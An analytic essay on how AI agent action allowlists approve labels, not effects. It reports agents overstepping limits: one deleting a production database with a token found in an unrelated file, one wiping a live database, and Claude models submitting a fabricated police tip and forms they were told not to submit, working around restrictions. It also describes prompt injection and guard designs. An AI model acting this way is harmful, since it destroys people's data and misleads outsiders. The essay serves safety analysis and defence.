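# The gap between an approved action's label and its real effects

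## What an action list approves and what it leaves open

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools to read files, run shell commands, send messages or issue refunds. Nobody can fully predict which call the model will propose next, so developers often put a second program, the guard, between the model and the tools. The guard compares each proposed call with an action list (also called a whitelist or allowlist), which is the set of action types the agent may use without further permission. It lets calls of listed types run, and rejects any other call or holds it until a person approves it.

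The design is attractive because it does not depend on the model behaving well. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, three universities and elsewhere, treats the model as an untrusted component and leaves enforcement to a reference monitor, which is trusted code that permits or rejects every request according to a stated policy. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a guard of this sort. Users write allow, ask and deny rules, the program around the model applies them, and no instruction in a prompt changes what they permit. A rule can be as broad as "Bash", which covers every Unix shell command, or as narrow as one exact command line. Claude Code also has a built-in set of commands that Anthropic classes as read-only, such as listing a directory or searching a file, and these mostly run without asking the user for approval.

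Suppose an agent of this kind runs for three months and logs forty thousand calls, all of listed types. Its operator shows the log to a safety reviewer and argues that no harmful effect occurred because only approved actions ran.

That argument runs together things that need separate names. An action label is the name or category under which somebody approved an action, such as "read file" or "issue refund". A concrete action is the call the agent actually made, with its arguments, through a given interface, at a given moment. The effect is everything the concrete action changed in the world, intended or not, and a side effect is any effect that the label does not mention. The operator's evidence is about labels and the conclusion is about effects. To get from one to the other, the operator needs a further premise:

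*Every concrete action with a listed label, issued from any safe state the agent may meet, leads to another safe state.*

With this premise, the argument holds by induction. The world starts safe and each approved action keeps it safe, so it ends safe, provided nobody else makes it unsafe in the meantime. Without the premise, the log shows only that the guard enforced its policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what users and developers wanted, and that verifying this remains an open research problem. In *PolicyBank*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found the same assumption in all the software that enforces rules on agents. The software treats the written policy as complete and correct, so it enforces the policy even where the policy has gaps.

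### The gap in two lines

S is the set of possible states of the world, and A is the set of concrete actions. A labelling function λ gives each concrete action *a* its label λ(*a*). A transition function T gives the next state, T(*s*, *a*), when action *a* runs in state *s*. Only some states count as safe. Choi and colleagues define a policy as a function of both the state and the concrete action. A guard that reads only labels uses much less information. It is a function *g* that returns "allow" or "block" for each label.

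Take two state-and-action pairs, (*s*₁, *a*₁) and (*s*₂, *a*₂), whose actions share a label. Let T(*s*₁, *a*₁) be safe and T(*s*₂, *a*₂) unsafe. Then *g* must either block the safe action or allow the unsafe one. The proof:

1. Since λ(*a*₁) = λ(*a*₂), the guard returns the same verdict for both actions.
2. If that verdict is "allow", the unsafe action runs; if it is "block", the safe action does not.

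Suppose a storage tool has the label "delete volume". The agent calls `delete_volume("scratch-7")`, which deletes temporary files that nobody needs from a job that finished last week. It also calls `delete_volume("prod-db")`, which deletes the only copy of the company's customer records. If the operator puts "delete volume" on the list, the agent can make both calls, and if the operator takes it off, the agent can't tidy up. Better code inside *g* cannot help, because both calls have the same label. A well-behaved model might never make the second call, but the operator installed the guard to avoid relying on the model for safety.

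Many real guards have a third verdict, which is to ask a person. The proof still holds, because a guard that sees only labels must ask about both deletions or neither. If it asks, the decision passes to someone who can look at the concrete action, but that person also gets a prompt for every harmless deletion. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that the person may not understand the prompt and may approve something malicious.

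The proof applies only to mixed labels, which cover both safe and unsafe cases. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) sorts tools by their effects into four kinds: pure, read, write, and destructive. Pure tools compute from their arguments and touch nothing else, while destructive tools make changes that nobody can undo. The "pure" label is not mixed, so a guard can always allow a pure tool, such as one that turns "next Friday" into a date. Labels further along the scale soon become mixed, and even "read" is mixed if safety includes confidentiality.

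The proof also holds if the guard reads more than the label, such as the arguments and the result of a database lookup. If two situations give the guard the same input and only one ends safely, the same two lines apply. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, makes a closely related argument from the agent's side. Suppose an agent sends a request that changes something, the server carries it out, and the reply gets lost. The agent receives a timeout, as it might have if the change had never gone through. Retrying may duplicate an irreversible effect in the first case, and not retrying leaves the task unfinished in the second. No policy that uses only the timeout can guarantee the right move in both cases, however capable the model is.

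In control theory, a supervisor watches a plant, the real system under control, and disables some of its events. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) restates the classical result that a supervisor producing the specified behaviour exists if and only if the specification is controllable and observable. "Controllable" means roughly that the specification never requires the supervisor to stop an event it has no power to stop. "Observable" means that it never requires conflicting decisions after histories that look identical to the supervisor, a condition that a mixed label violates on a small scale.

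Wang describes two remedies for the agent's problem, and both also apply to guards. The interface can expose enough information to distinguish the two situations, or the tool's designer can change the operation until one response is safe in both, for instance by making a repeated request harmless. In Wang's tests with three families of language models, interfaces with explicit effect semantics reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points and unsafe commits by 50.0. For the storage tool, the second remedy might be a delete call that moves the volume to a bin and keeps it there for thirty days. Including "delete volume" on an action list would then be far safer, though taking prod-db offline for an hour would still cause harm.

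### Where the gap comes from

An action's arguments, its timing, and the state of the environment can all vary while its label stays the same. A model of the world that leaves out an effect can cause trouble in any of these cases.

Arguments made the difference in a real case, as they do in the delete example. Claude Code once let the network utility ping run without human approval. Ping tests whether another machine answers, which sounds harmless, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts an attack that used the command's arguments to carry secrets off a developer's machine. The shell is the extreme case, since its argument is an entire program. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) examined the tools of one coding-agent session and, for each class of effect, removed every tool that declared it except the shell. Half of the classes were still reachable. That result comes from a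 single session and a single reading of the tool descriptions, but it is unsurprising given what the shell can run.

The same command with the same arguments can have different effects in different environments. Claude Code's read-only set includes the command that changes directory and the read-only forms of git, the version-control program. But when the agent combines them to run git in a different directory, Claude Code asks for approval in its manual mode. Anthropic's reason is that git can execute scripts stored in the directory where it runs. The text of a git command does not show whether the directory contains such scripts.

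The guard checks a call in one state, but the call runs in a different, possibly later, state. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe an agent with 1,500 euros to spend on a trip. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The workflow aborts and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. A guard that checked the budget before each booking could have found 1,500 euros unspent both times and passed both. In the notation above, it would have evaluated T(*s*, *a*), when the actual result was T(*s*′, *a*).

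A rule about arguments, state or timing can also fail because its writer worked from an incomplete model of the action. Any such model is an abstraction, which treats many real situations as one. Kovalenko and Redchych class sending an email as destructive because the recipients have read it, even though the mailbox only gains a message. A designer who modeled only the mailbox would class it as an ordinary write, and no extra check within that model would account for the recipients. A shield, a guard that engineers compute from a formal model of the environment, has the same weakness.

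Most tools come without an adequate account of their effects. Tool schemas, the machine-readable descriptions that agents receive, mainly cover how to call a tool, as *Contract2Tool* (2026) observes. They do not fully specify what state the tool requires, what it produces or how risky it is. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools, has fields for marking a tool as read-only or destructive. Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 tools on reachable servers in its official registry and found those fields in wide use. However, the fields give only coarse hints about a call as a whole, and the protocol's specification describes them as advisory.

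### The same difficulty in early AI

The transition function dates back at least to McCarthy's *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), which uses *s*′ = result(*e*, *s*) for the situation that follows when event *e* occurs in situation *s*. McCarthy wanted programs that could reason about actions from stated facts. This meant writing down what each action requires and what it changes, and both tasks turned out to be open-ended.

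The qualification problem is that nobody can list every precondition of an action. McCarthy's example is a rule about a boat, which says that if people get in and somebody propels the boat across the river, they get out on the other side. The rule is too rigid to be true, since the boat may leak or have no oars. If those conditions are added, a critic will think of another, and McCarthy supplies an absurd one involving a passing hawk and the exhaust stack of a diesel boat. Ideally, the rule would say that the boat will get across "unless something prevents it", without having to specify in advance what might.

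The ramification problem concerns the other half, the indirect effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* credits its first description to a 1987 work by Finger and illustrates it with a person who walks into a room and so brings their shirt into the room too. Lin (1995) gives a less trivial case, a suitcase with two locks that is open only when both locks are open. Opening the left lock opens the suitcase if the right lock is already open and leaves it shut otherwise, and the description "open the left lock" doesn't indicate which will happen. If an open suitcase is the unsafe state, "open the left lock" is a mixed label of the kind that defeats the guard.

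An operator who tries to supply the missing premise for "delete volume" meets both problems, because there is no obvious end to the conditions under which a deletion is harmless or to the other things it may break. These lists are open-ended for the same reason as McCarthy's, although he worried about actions that fail to do their job and the operator worries about actions that also do damage. McCarthy also thought the hardest unsolved case was stating the effects of concurrent actions, as with the flight and the hotel.

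Effects are easier to specify in software than in nature, because engineers design tools and can declare what they do. For each tool, Kovalenko and Redchych require an effect category, a flag for whether repeating the call changes anything further, and a pattern naming the resources the call reads and writes. Their checker then replays a recorded run and uses these declarations to decide mechanically whether the agent broke one of their safety rules, for example by deleting something without the user's confirmation. This works in a test world whose entire state the experimenters generated, but outside it, other parties react. In one of Trofimov and Novikov's cases, a supplier acts on an offer that the agent's workflow later withdraws, and the withdrawal does not undo what the supplier did. Declarations narrow the gap a good deal where the tool's owner controls everything the tool touches,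 but much less where outsiders are involved.

Logicians responded to the qualification problem with rules that hold by default and admit exceptions later. People who write safety arguments call a reason that upsets such a rule a defeater. It gives grounds to doubt that a piece of evidence supports a claim, or that the claim is true. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, use a familiar example in which Tweety is assumed to fly because Tweety is a bird, and the defeater is that Tweety is a penguin. In an engineering example from Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, the claim is that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the defeater is unexpected wind shear higher up. Goodenough and colleagues also work through a case that resembles the operator's three-month log. The claim is that the markings on a medical device's keypad are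 unambiguous, and part of the evidence is a set of logs with no observed user errors. They ask whether the logs are accurate, whether there were enough trials to expose an ambiguity, and whether the users and conditions of use were typical. A reviewer can ask the operator the same questions, and can add that an approved deletion may have destroyed something not mentioned in its label.

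## Permitted calls with unforeseen effects: three incidents of 2026

An incident in April 2026 closely resembled the deletion of `prod-db` in the storage example, and two more incidents followed in July. In all three, an AI agent made a call that it had the technical means to make and that nothing blocked, and the harm came from a fact about the environment that nobody had checked. The published accounts do not describe an action list, so the incidents do not test one directly. They are still relevant to the operator's missing premise, because we can ask whether a reasonable operator would have listed each call's label, and what would have had to be true for the call to do no harm.

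### A deleted volume at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026 it lost its production database, the live one its customers depend on, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had been using Cursor, an AI coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Most of what the public knows comes from two parties with a stake in the incident. Crane gave his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* the next day, while the data was still missing. Abdelwahab responded for Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, after Railway had recovered it.

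The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a separate environment where developers try out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway. This required an API token, a string that proves a program is acting for an account holder, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent a single web request that called Railway's `volumeDelete` operation with the ID of a volume that held the production database. Crane says this took nine seconds.

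The token, rather than an action list, authorised this call. Railway's servers checked that the token was valid and ran the deletion, as they would have for a deployment script. Crane's project had written rules for the agent, and Cursor adds its own, but these were instructions in the model's prompt, and Crane himself calls such instructions advisory. One rule that the agent quoted afterwards forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Strictly enforcing that rule would not have blocked the request, because deleting a volume is not a git command.

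An action list would have stopped the call only if it left out the call's label. A list that contained "delete volume" would have allowed it. So would a list with the broader entry "Bash", because the agent sent the request from the command line with curl, a standard program for web requests. An operator whose agent manages staging storage has good reason to list volume deletion, and most people who run coding agents have reason to list at least some shell commands.

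The label omits the details that made this deletion a disaster, beginning with what the token could do. Crane had created it to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service, and he writes that Railway did not warn him it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab confirms that the token had account-wide scope, the broadest of four levels of access. The narrower levels are tokens for one workspace, tokens for one project (which a user can limit to a single environment), and OAuth, which lets a user grant an outside app specific permissions.

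The two men disagree about whether Crane could have avoided this. Crane complains that Railway offers no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says the right scope existed, but the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. His list contradicts Crane on environments but mostly supports him on operations, since nothing in it apart from OAuth separates changing a domain from deleting a volume. A token limited to staging would probably have failed on a production volume, but a token for the production project would presumably have worked as well as the one the agent found.

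The deletion was permanent because it went through Railway's API, the interface that programs use, which deleted volumes immediately with no way to recover them. Volumes deleted through the dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems by hand, stayed recoverable for 48 hours. So even a guard that used the volume's ID to look up its contents could not have predicted the result without also knowing which interface the call would use.

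The deletion also affected the backups, and the accounts disagree most about how. Crane reports that Railway keeps a volume's backups inside the volume, and he quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups." He says the snapshots were deleted with the data, and the newest copy he could recover was three months old. Abdelwahab describes two sets of backups. Customers can schedule their own, and Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" even for customers who haven't configured any. He says the old API path performed a cascading delete, which removes a record along with the records that depend on it, and that this made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard.

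These versions conflict less than they seem to, because Crane describes what a customer could see and do that weekend, while Abdelwahab describes what Railway still held. However, Abdelwahab does not dispute the line from the documentation or say which copy Railway restored from.

For more than thirty hours Railway could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. PocketOS went back to the three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. His post stops there. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduced a message of 27 April in which Crane wrote that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. On 30 April, Leib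 (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that both sides had confirmed the restoration. The final damage was therefore much smaller than Crane's post suggests, but PocketOS could not have repaired it alone.

Railway has since added the 48-hour wait to deletions made through the API, and it now delays deleting the backups too. Abdelwahab adds that the company will review how customers choose a token's scope.

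An undo window is an example of Wang's second remedy, which is to change the operation until it is safe in more situations. With a window in place, people have to show that somebody will notice a harmful deletion within 48 hours and that the undo will then restore everything, but they no longer have to show in advance that every deletion is harmless. Crane would have met the deadline, since he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. A company that deleted a volume used only for its quarterly accounts might not find out for weeks.

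Whether an undo restores everything depends on details like the cascade. If Railway had delayed only the volume's deletion and deleted the backup records immediately, a customer who pressed "undo" would have recovered the data without its history. The undo window also has to cover every route to the deletion. Railway already had a window in April, but it did not help because an older route bypassed it. Nor does a window prevent an outage. Under the new rule, PocketOS would presumably still have been without its database until someone noticed and restored the volume, which would take minutes or hours instead of a weekend.

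Crane also wants a confirmation before the deletion that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. Typing the name doesn't meet that requirement, because an agent can do it too. Approval through a separate channel does, provided the agent has no access to that channel, but a person again has to answer a prompt for every harmless deletion. Much of the appeal of an undo window is that it requires no extra work when the agent is right.

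Railway also recommends that agents connect through its Model Context Protocol server instead of using a raw API token. Users of that server choose which workspaces and projects an agent may reach, and the tokens are short-lived and never stored in a file on disk. These measures limit what a call can touch, but Abdelwahab goes further and argues that an agent connected this way cannot go rogue, because Railway has fixed its set of tools in advance. This is a shorter version of the operator's argument from the three-month log. It would hold only if every tool were harmless with any arguments the agent might supply, in every project a user might select.

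Several assumptions about the environment were false at once in this case, and a safety argument needs to pick out the one that mattered most. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect staging only, and that it had not checked whether different environments shared the volume's ID. An explanation that a model produces on request, after the event, is weak evidence of what led to the call. The guess it describes is nevertheless the right thing to examine. If the volume had really belonged to staging alone, the broad token, the missing undo and the cascade would together have cost PocketOS some test data. A guard could have asked Railway about the volume before letting the call run, and the sentence for it to check is:

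*No production service uses the volume whose ID appears in this call.*

### A live database in the place of a disposable one

The command in the second case sounds much less dangerous than "delete volume". A developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website, which stored its data in a database hosted by Supabase. The developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database and let it read the code, run commands and repair problems in the schema (the definition of the database's tables and how they relate). Within about ten minutes, the agent had emptied the database. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) gives the date as 28 July and notes that the developer had granted the agent access to production. The account comes from the developer's Reddit post, which Antipov (2026) relays in the most detail in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил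 о своей ошибке*.

The agent was using Prisma, a tool for defining and changing a database's structure, or schema. Prisma makes changes through migrations, which are files of database commands that run in order. The command was `prisma migrate diff`, which is meant to compare two versions of a schema, not to change a live database.

To make the comparison, Prisma sometimes has to determine what structure the existing migrations would produce. Older versions do this using a second, disposable database called the shadow database. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post on Prisma's company blog, explains that each run starts by wiping the shadow database, then replays the project's whole migration history in it and examines the result. Prisma wipes the database without a prompt because it is supposed to contain nothing of value. Prisma usually creates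 and removes the shadow database itself, but many hosting companies do not allow this, so their customers have to supply its address by hand.

The agent set `--shadow-database-url`, the command-line option for that address, to the address of the production database. Prisma therefore wiped the live data and began to rebuild the tables from the project's migration files, which were out of date. The reset affected all 22 tables, and two of them, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, disappeared because the migrations had never included them. The site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools and 21 comparison configurations, along with its users, reviews and likes.

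A few minutes later the agent, which had been sending routine progress reports, wrote that it had to stop and check for possible damage. It then told the developer that the database was destroyed and that it was to blame, a line Antipov quotes in his headline. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources. The site was a hobby project, and the main consequence was the work of repopulating it.

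An action list would have been even less likely to help here than at PocketOS. A careful operator who wanted an agent to plan database changes but not make them might well list `prisma migrate diff` and leave out `prisma migrate reset`, whose declared purpose is to wipe a database. That list would have allowed the call that destroyed the data. A filter for words such as "drop", "delete" or "reset" would have found none of them in the names of the command and the setting. Prisma did not malfunction. Its documentation describes the wipe and warns users not to give the main and shadow databases the same address, since that might delete all their data.

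A rule that checked the command's arguments could have caught the mistake by comparing the two addresses, if its author had known that this setting decides which database Prisma erases. Antipov recommends a blunter policy, under which agents get read-only access by default and a separate test database, and a person confirms any command that changes a schema or deletes data, including, in Antipov's view, every `prisma migrate` command. With read-only credentials, the wipe would have failed. Confirmation is less certain to help, because the developer would have seen a comparison command containing a long address and would have had to recognise the address and know what the setting does.

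In a response published two days after the incident, Madden argues that losses of this kind are failures of tools more than of agents. Database tools have traditionally relied on users to know what they are doing, and warnings are a poor defence against an agent that is trying to finish a task. When a tool blocks an unsupervised run, its error message often names the flag that overrides the block. Madden recounts an earlier case in which a request about one schema field ended with 87 dropped tables, because a configuration file pointed to production and the tool did not check for this. In the July incident, the tool gave no warning because wiping a shadow database is part of the normal procedure.

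Prisma 8, the version that Madden's post promotes, removes the dangerous operations. The post is a vendor's description of its own product and includes no measurements of how agents behave with it, but it describes the design in enough detail to assess. Prisma 8 has no reset command. It also has no shadow database, because it plans a migration by comparing two stored descriptions of the schema, called contracts, without connecting to any database. This makes planning a migration what Kovalenko and Redchych call a pure tool. An operator can put it on an action list without worrying that the agent will supply the wrong database address, because planning no longer uses one. This fully remedies the problem behind the July incident, as long as the agent uses the new tool.

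Applying a migration still changes a database, so Prisma 8 surrounds that step with checks. Each database carries a marker that records which version of the contract it currently satisfies, and each migration declares the version it starts from and the version it produces. If the marker does not match the starting version, Prisma refuses to run the migration before anything changes. Individual operations have checks of their own. In Madden's example, an operation adds a column called `phone` to the table of users:

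1. Before the change, Prisma confirms that the table has no column of that name.
2. It adds the column.
3. It confirms that the column now exists, and if this last check fails it aborts the migration and leaves the database as it was.

Prisma 8 also classifies every operation as additive, widening, data or destructive, and a reviewer or another program can read the classification before anything runs. The `db update` command, meant for quick changes during development, stops if a change would destroy data and lists exactly what it would destroy. A user or an agent can accept that list with a flag, but the acceptance covers only the listed operations. Madden contrasts this with older flags, which covered any losses a command turned out to cause.

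The marker catches a wrong connection string, one of the mistakes Madden lists, only when the wrong database is at a different version from the right one. If a company's staging and production databases are both at version 12, and an agent plans to move staging to version 13 while its configuration points to production, the marker matches and, on Madden's description, the migration runs. The marker records a database's structure, so it cannot distinguish staging from production when their structures are the same.

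The check after each step has a similar gap. It confirms the operation's stated effect, in this case a new column, but does not test for side effects. The migration will still pass if the unexpected column causes an older program to fail.

Madden concedes that no tool can stop an agent that holds the database's credentials from connecting directly and running any command. Prisma 8 can report afterwards that a database no longer matches its recorded contract, but this does not restore lost data. As a remedy, Madden describes a planned service that would take a backup and immediately run the migration remotely, so that the agent could request a change without holding the credentials. PocketOS had the same weakness. The agent there sent a raw request to Railway's API, so careful design in the dashboard made no difference.

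The developer's setup needed one fact to hold for `prisma migrate diff` to be the harmless comparison its name suggests, and anyone with both addresses could have tested it before the command ran:

*The database at the address given in `--shadow-database-url` is a different database from the one that serves the live site.*

### Example text on a real police form

At PocketOS and in the Prisma case, an agent damaged its own user's data. The third incident involved outsiders. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, sorts actions the company had not intended into four groups. In one group, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have, including some belonging to American government agencies. The other groups concern a software flaw on a server, data behind a token or a fee, and limits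 on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

The best-known case began on 18 July at 11:27 p.m. Claude Haiku 4.5 was running in an automated process that required it to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote in the form that it might have information and recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), citing Anthropic's report, notes that the page contained no description of a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

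Anthropic had given the model a list of prohibitions: never open or sign in to accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or make destructive submissions. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions." The tip was therefore permitted, because the list allowed everything it did not prohibit, the opposite of how an action list works. An action list for this task would probably have permitted the tip too. An agent that performs example tasks on web pages can do very little without submitting forms, since even a search box is usually a form. The list would therefore have included "submit form," a label that covers actions with very different effects, from running a search to sending a tip.

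The ban on destructive submissions is the only one of Anthropic's instructions that concerns effects. The model had to judge the effect of each submission, and a tip form looks harmless by that standard because submitting one deletes nothing and only adds a short message to a database. The harm could come from what people do after reading the message. Detectives could spend time on a false lead, or a family could hear that a witness has come forward.

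Anthropic's reading of the transcript is that when Claude invented a witness statement, it "appears to have only been producing example content for the task" and was not trying to mislead anyone. The company adds that its view may change with further analysis. On this reading, the statement was filler, like the invented name a programmer types into a form to test it. Filler is harmless on a practice page, where nobody acts on what the form collects, and the tip makes sense as an example only on the assumption that no detective would receive it. The published evidence does not establish that the model explicitly believed this. Whether or not it did, the evaluation's design depended on much the same assumption, because it combined invented tasks with live pages and left the forms working.

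Two other cases in the same group show more directly how a permitted step can cause harm when a model misunderstands its environment. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a separate evaluation in which Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to fill in forms and stop before submitting them. The model submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. The same click would have been harmless if that page had existed. In the other case, an unreleased research model had a practice copy of a government form to work on. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form.

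Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to what it calls persistence: when Claude cannot complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company is changing its training to make this rarer. The police tip does not fit the pattern well, because no restriction prevented the model from submitting the form, so a model that always stopped at restrictions could still have sent the tip.

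The tip did no known harm. It went to spam, and the site never forwarded it to investigators. Police officials did not explain why. The department found no sign of unauthorised access to its systems, but it did not find the outcome reassuring, and objected to an AI system presenting fabricated information as if it came from someone with knowledge of a homicide. The objection is sound, and the department was also right about the outcome as evidence. Harmless outcomes give little support to a claim that the agent's actions are safe when those outcomes depend on other people's filters, and Anthropic had neither designed nor tested whatever sent this tip to spam on the recipient's side.

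Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it happened. The company then stopped the automated process, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police say they learned of the tip on 7 October. A note in Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October and says the company shared the finding as soon as it finished its technical review. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

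The false tip was harder to notice than the damage in the other two incidents. Crane knew about the deletion within minutes because his company's software stopped working, and the developer with the Supabase database knew because the agent reported the damage. The false tip broke nothing that belonged to Anthropic. The form accepted the text, the task continued, and a log of calls would have shown an ordinary submission with no error. Somebody had to compare the text with the page to recognise the problem. An undo window of 48 hours would have closed about ten weeks before anyone looked. Even a longer window could not have undone the tip's effect on a detective once it had reached the homicide unit.

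Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had previously done so only for cybersecurity evaluations and some others it considered high-risk. The suspension will last until the company has confirmed that its monitoring "reliably" catches such behaviour. It has also moved some public evaluations offline and abandoned others. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic announced no change in the report to web access in its customer products.

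The monitoring consists of new measures that detect and block such actions. Anthropic says that they blocked all the reported cases in tests, but the company developed them in response to known cases, so this result doesn't show how well they work on cases that nobody has found yet. Bot Mutiny quotes a statement by Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, who welcomed the disclosure but thought it underlined the need for independent verification.

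Monitoring requires recognising a harmful submission among thousands of ordinary ones, which takes some grasp of what the text would mean to the person who receives it. The suspension avoids this problem by disconnecting the evaluation, so nothing the model writes reaches a real recipient. However, an evaluation on stored pages cannot show how an agent deals with the live web. Public benchmarks for web search run on the live internet by default, as Anthropic points out, so other developers who use them face the same choice.

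Disconnection also gives the evaluation's designers something simple to test. They can put a form on an outside server of their own, have the agent submit it from inside the evaluation, and see whether anything arrives. In July something would have arrived, and the sentence that the evaluation depended on would have failed the test:

*No form that the agent submits during this evaluation can reach anyone outside Anthropic.*

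## Rules that read a call's arguments

An operator who finds the entry "delete volume" too broad can approve only some of the calls it covers. The narrower entry names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and the guard blocks any call that fails them. For example, an online shop's support agent might have a tool called `issue_refund`, which takes an order number and an amount. The shop's owner wants the agent to handle refunds of up to 100 dollars alone and leave larger ones to a person.

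Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, supplied an early model for such rules. In roughly their notation, the owner's rule is:

`allow issue_refund when { amount ≤ 100 }`

If the agent tries to refund 500 dollars, the guard puts 500 in place of `amount`, finds the condition false and blocks the call. Progent also blocks every call that no rule covers, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it. A sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a program can reach, would not enforce a rule about a call's arguments. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) gives the example of a 500-dollar charge by an agent with a 100-dollar limit. The sandbox lets the charge through because the agent is allowed to contact the payment service.

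Handwritten rules suit an agent with one job. For a general assistant, the right rules depend on the user's latest request, so Progent has a language model write them from that request and revise them as the agent learns more. Revision is risky because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Those instructions could cause the model to grant a new permission. Progent therefore applies new rules automatically only if they allow no call that the old rules block. It checks this with a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula. Lowering the refund limit from 100 to 60 passes the check, but raising it from 100 to 200 needs approval because it would newly allow some calls, such as a refund of 150.

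AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted injections. Progent cut the share of successful attacks on it from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues had the approver accept every expansion, to imitate a careless user, so none of this reduction came from refusals. The rules that the model wrote from the user's request alone had already cut the share to 2.5%.

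### Six refunds of 90 dollars

Six refunds of 90 dollars each satisfy the owner's rule but together cost the shop 540 dollars, more than the single refund that the guard blocked. Uchibeke, whose company develops a guard of this type, acknowledges that the guard judges each call separately and can miss many small transfers that add up to a forbidden total. A draft of its next version keeps running totals for each agent. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and named two main unresolved gaps, limits on aggregates and enforcement at run time.

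A guard needs memory to catch the six refunds. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a guard with memory, built mostly at Google. In their motivating example, a user asks an assistant to "refund the person who sent me money last week". A list of allowed tool names has to include the tool for sending money, which lets the agent send any amount to anyone. Nobody can set the amount and recipient in advance, because the agent learns them only by reading the transaction history.

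Sapien writes a policy for each task before the agent starts work. A separate language model receives the user's request and the documentation of the available tools. It sees no emails, web pages or files, so an attacker who has planted instructions there cannot influence the policy. The model drafts a policy, checks the draft against a list of common mistakes, and outputs a pattern of permitted calls together with short Python functions that test their arguments. For the request "refund order 8841, up to 100 dollars", the pattern might be:

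```
get_order(order_id="8841")@order
  . issue_refund(order_id="8841", amount=PREDICATE(within_limit))
```

The full stop means "then", and `@order` stores the first call and its result under the name `order`. The function `within_limit` could return true only if the amount is at most 100 dollars and no more than the customer paid. Suppose the customer paid 90. Sapien checks each call before it runs:

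1. The agent tries to refund 90 dollars immediately. Sapien blocks the call because the pattern starts with `get_order`.
2. The agent looks up the order. Sapien allows this and stores the result.
3. The agent tries to refund 500 dollars. `within_limit` returns false, and Sapien sends back an error naming the argument that failed, with the function's source code, so that the agent can correct itself.
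4. The agent refunds 90 dollars, and Sapien moves to the end of the pattern.
5. The agent tries to refund another 90 dollars. Nothing remains in the pattern, so Sapien blocks the call.

If a task needs several refunds, the policy can mark that step as repeatable. Sapien then collects the repeated calls in a list, and a function could in principle add up their amounts.

Between calls, Sapien keeps its position in the pattern and the results it has stored. That position can be ambiguous. In one example from Tiffany and colleagues, the agent must forward an invoice from a company called Acme and answer a question from Bob, and each job begins with an inbox search. A search for "Bob" could count as the start of either job. Sapien keeps both readings until the agent forwards a particular message, which only one reading permits, and then drops the other.

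Some requests, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", depend on a document that contains the actual tasks. The policy for that request allows the agent to fetch the list and leaves a part unwritten, which the policy-writing model fills in once the list arrives. A policy can also have a language model answer a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a given file. An attacker might trick that model, but the fixed conditions on the tool, the recipient and the order of calls would still apply.

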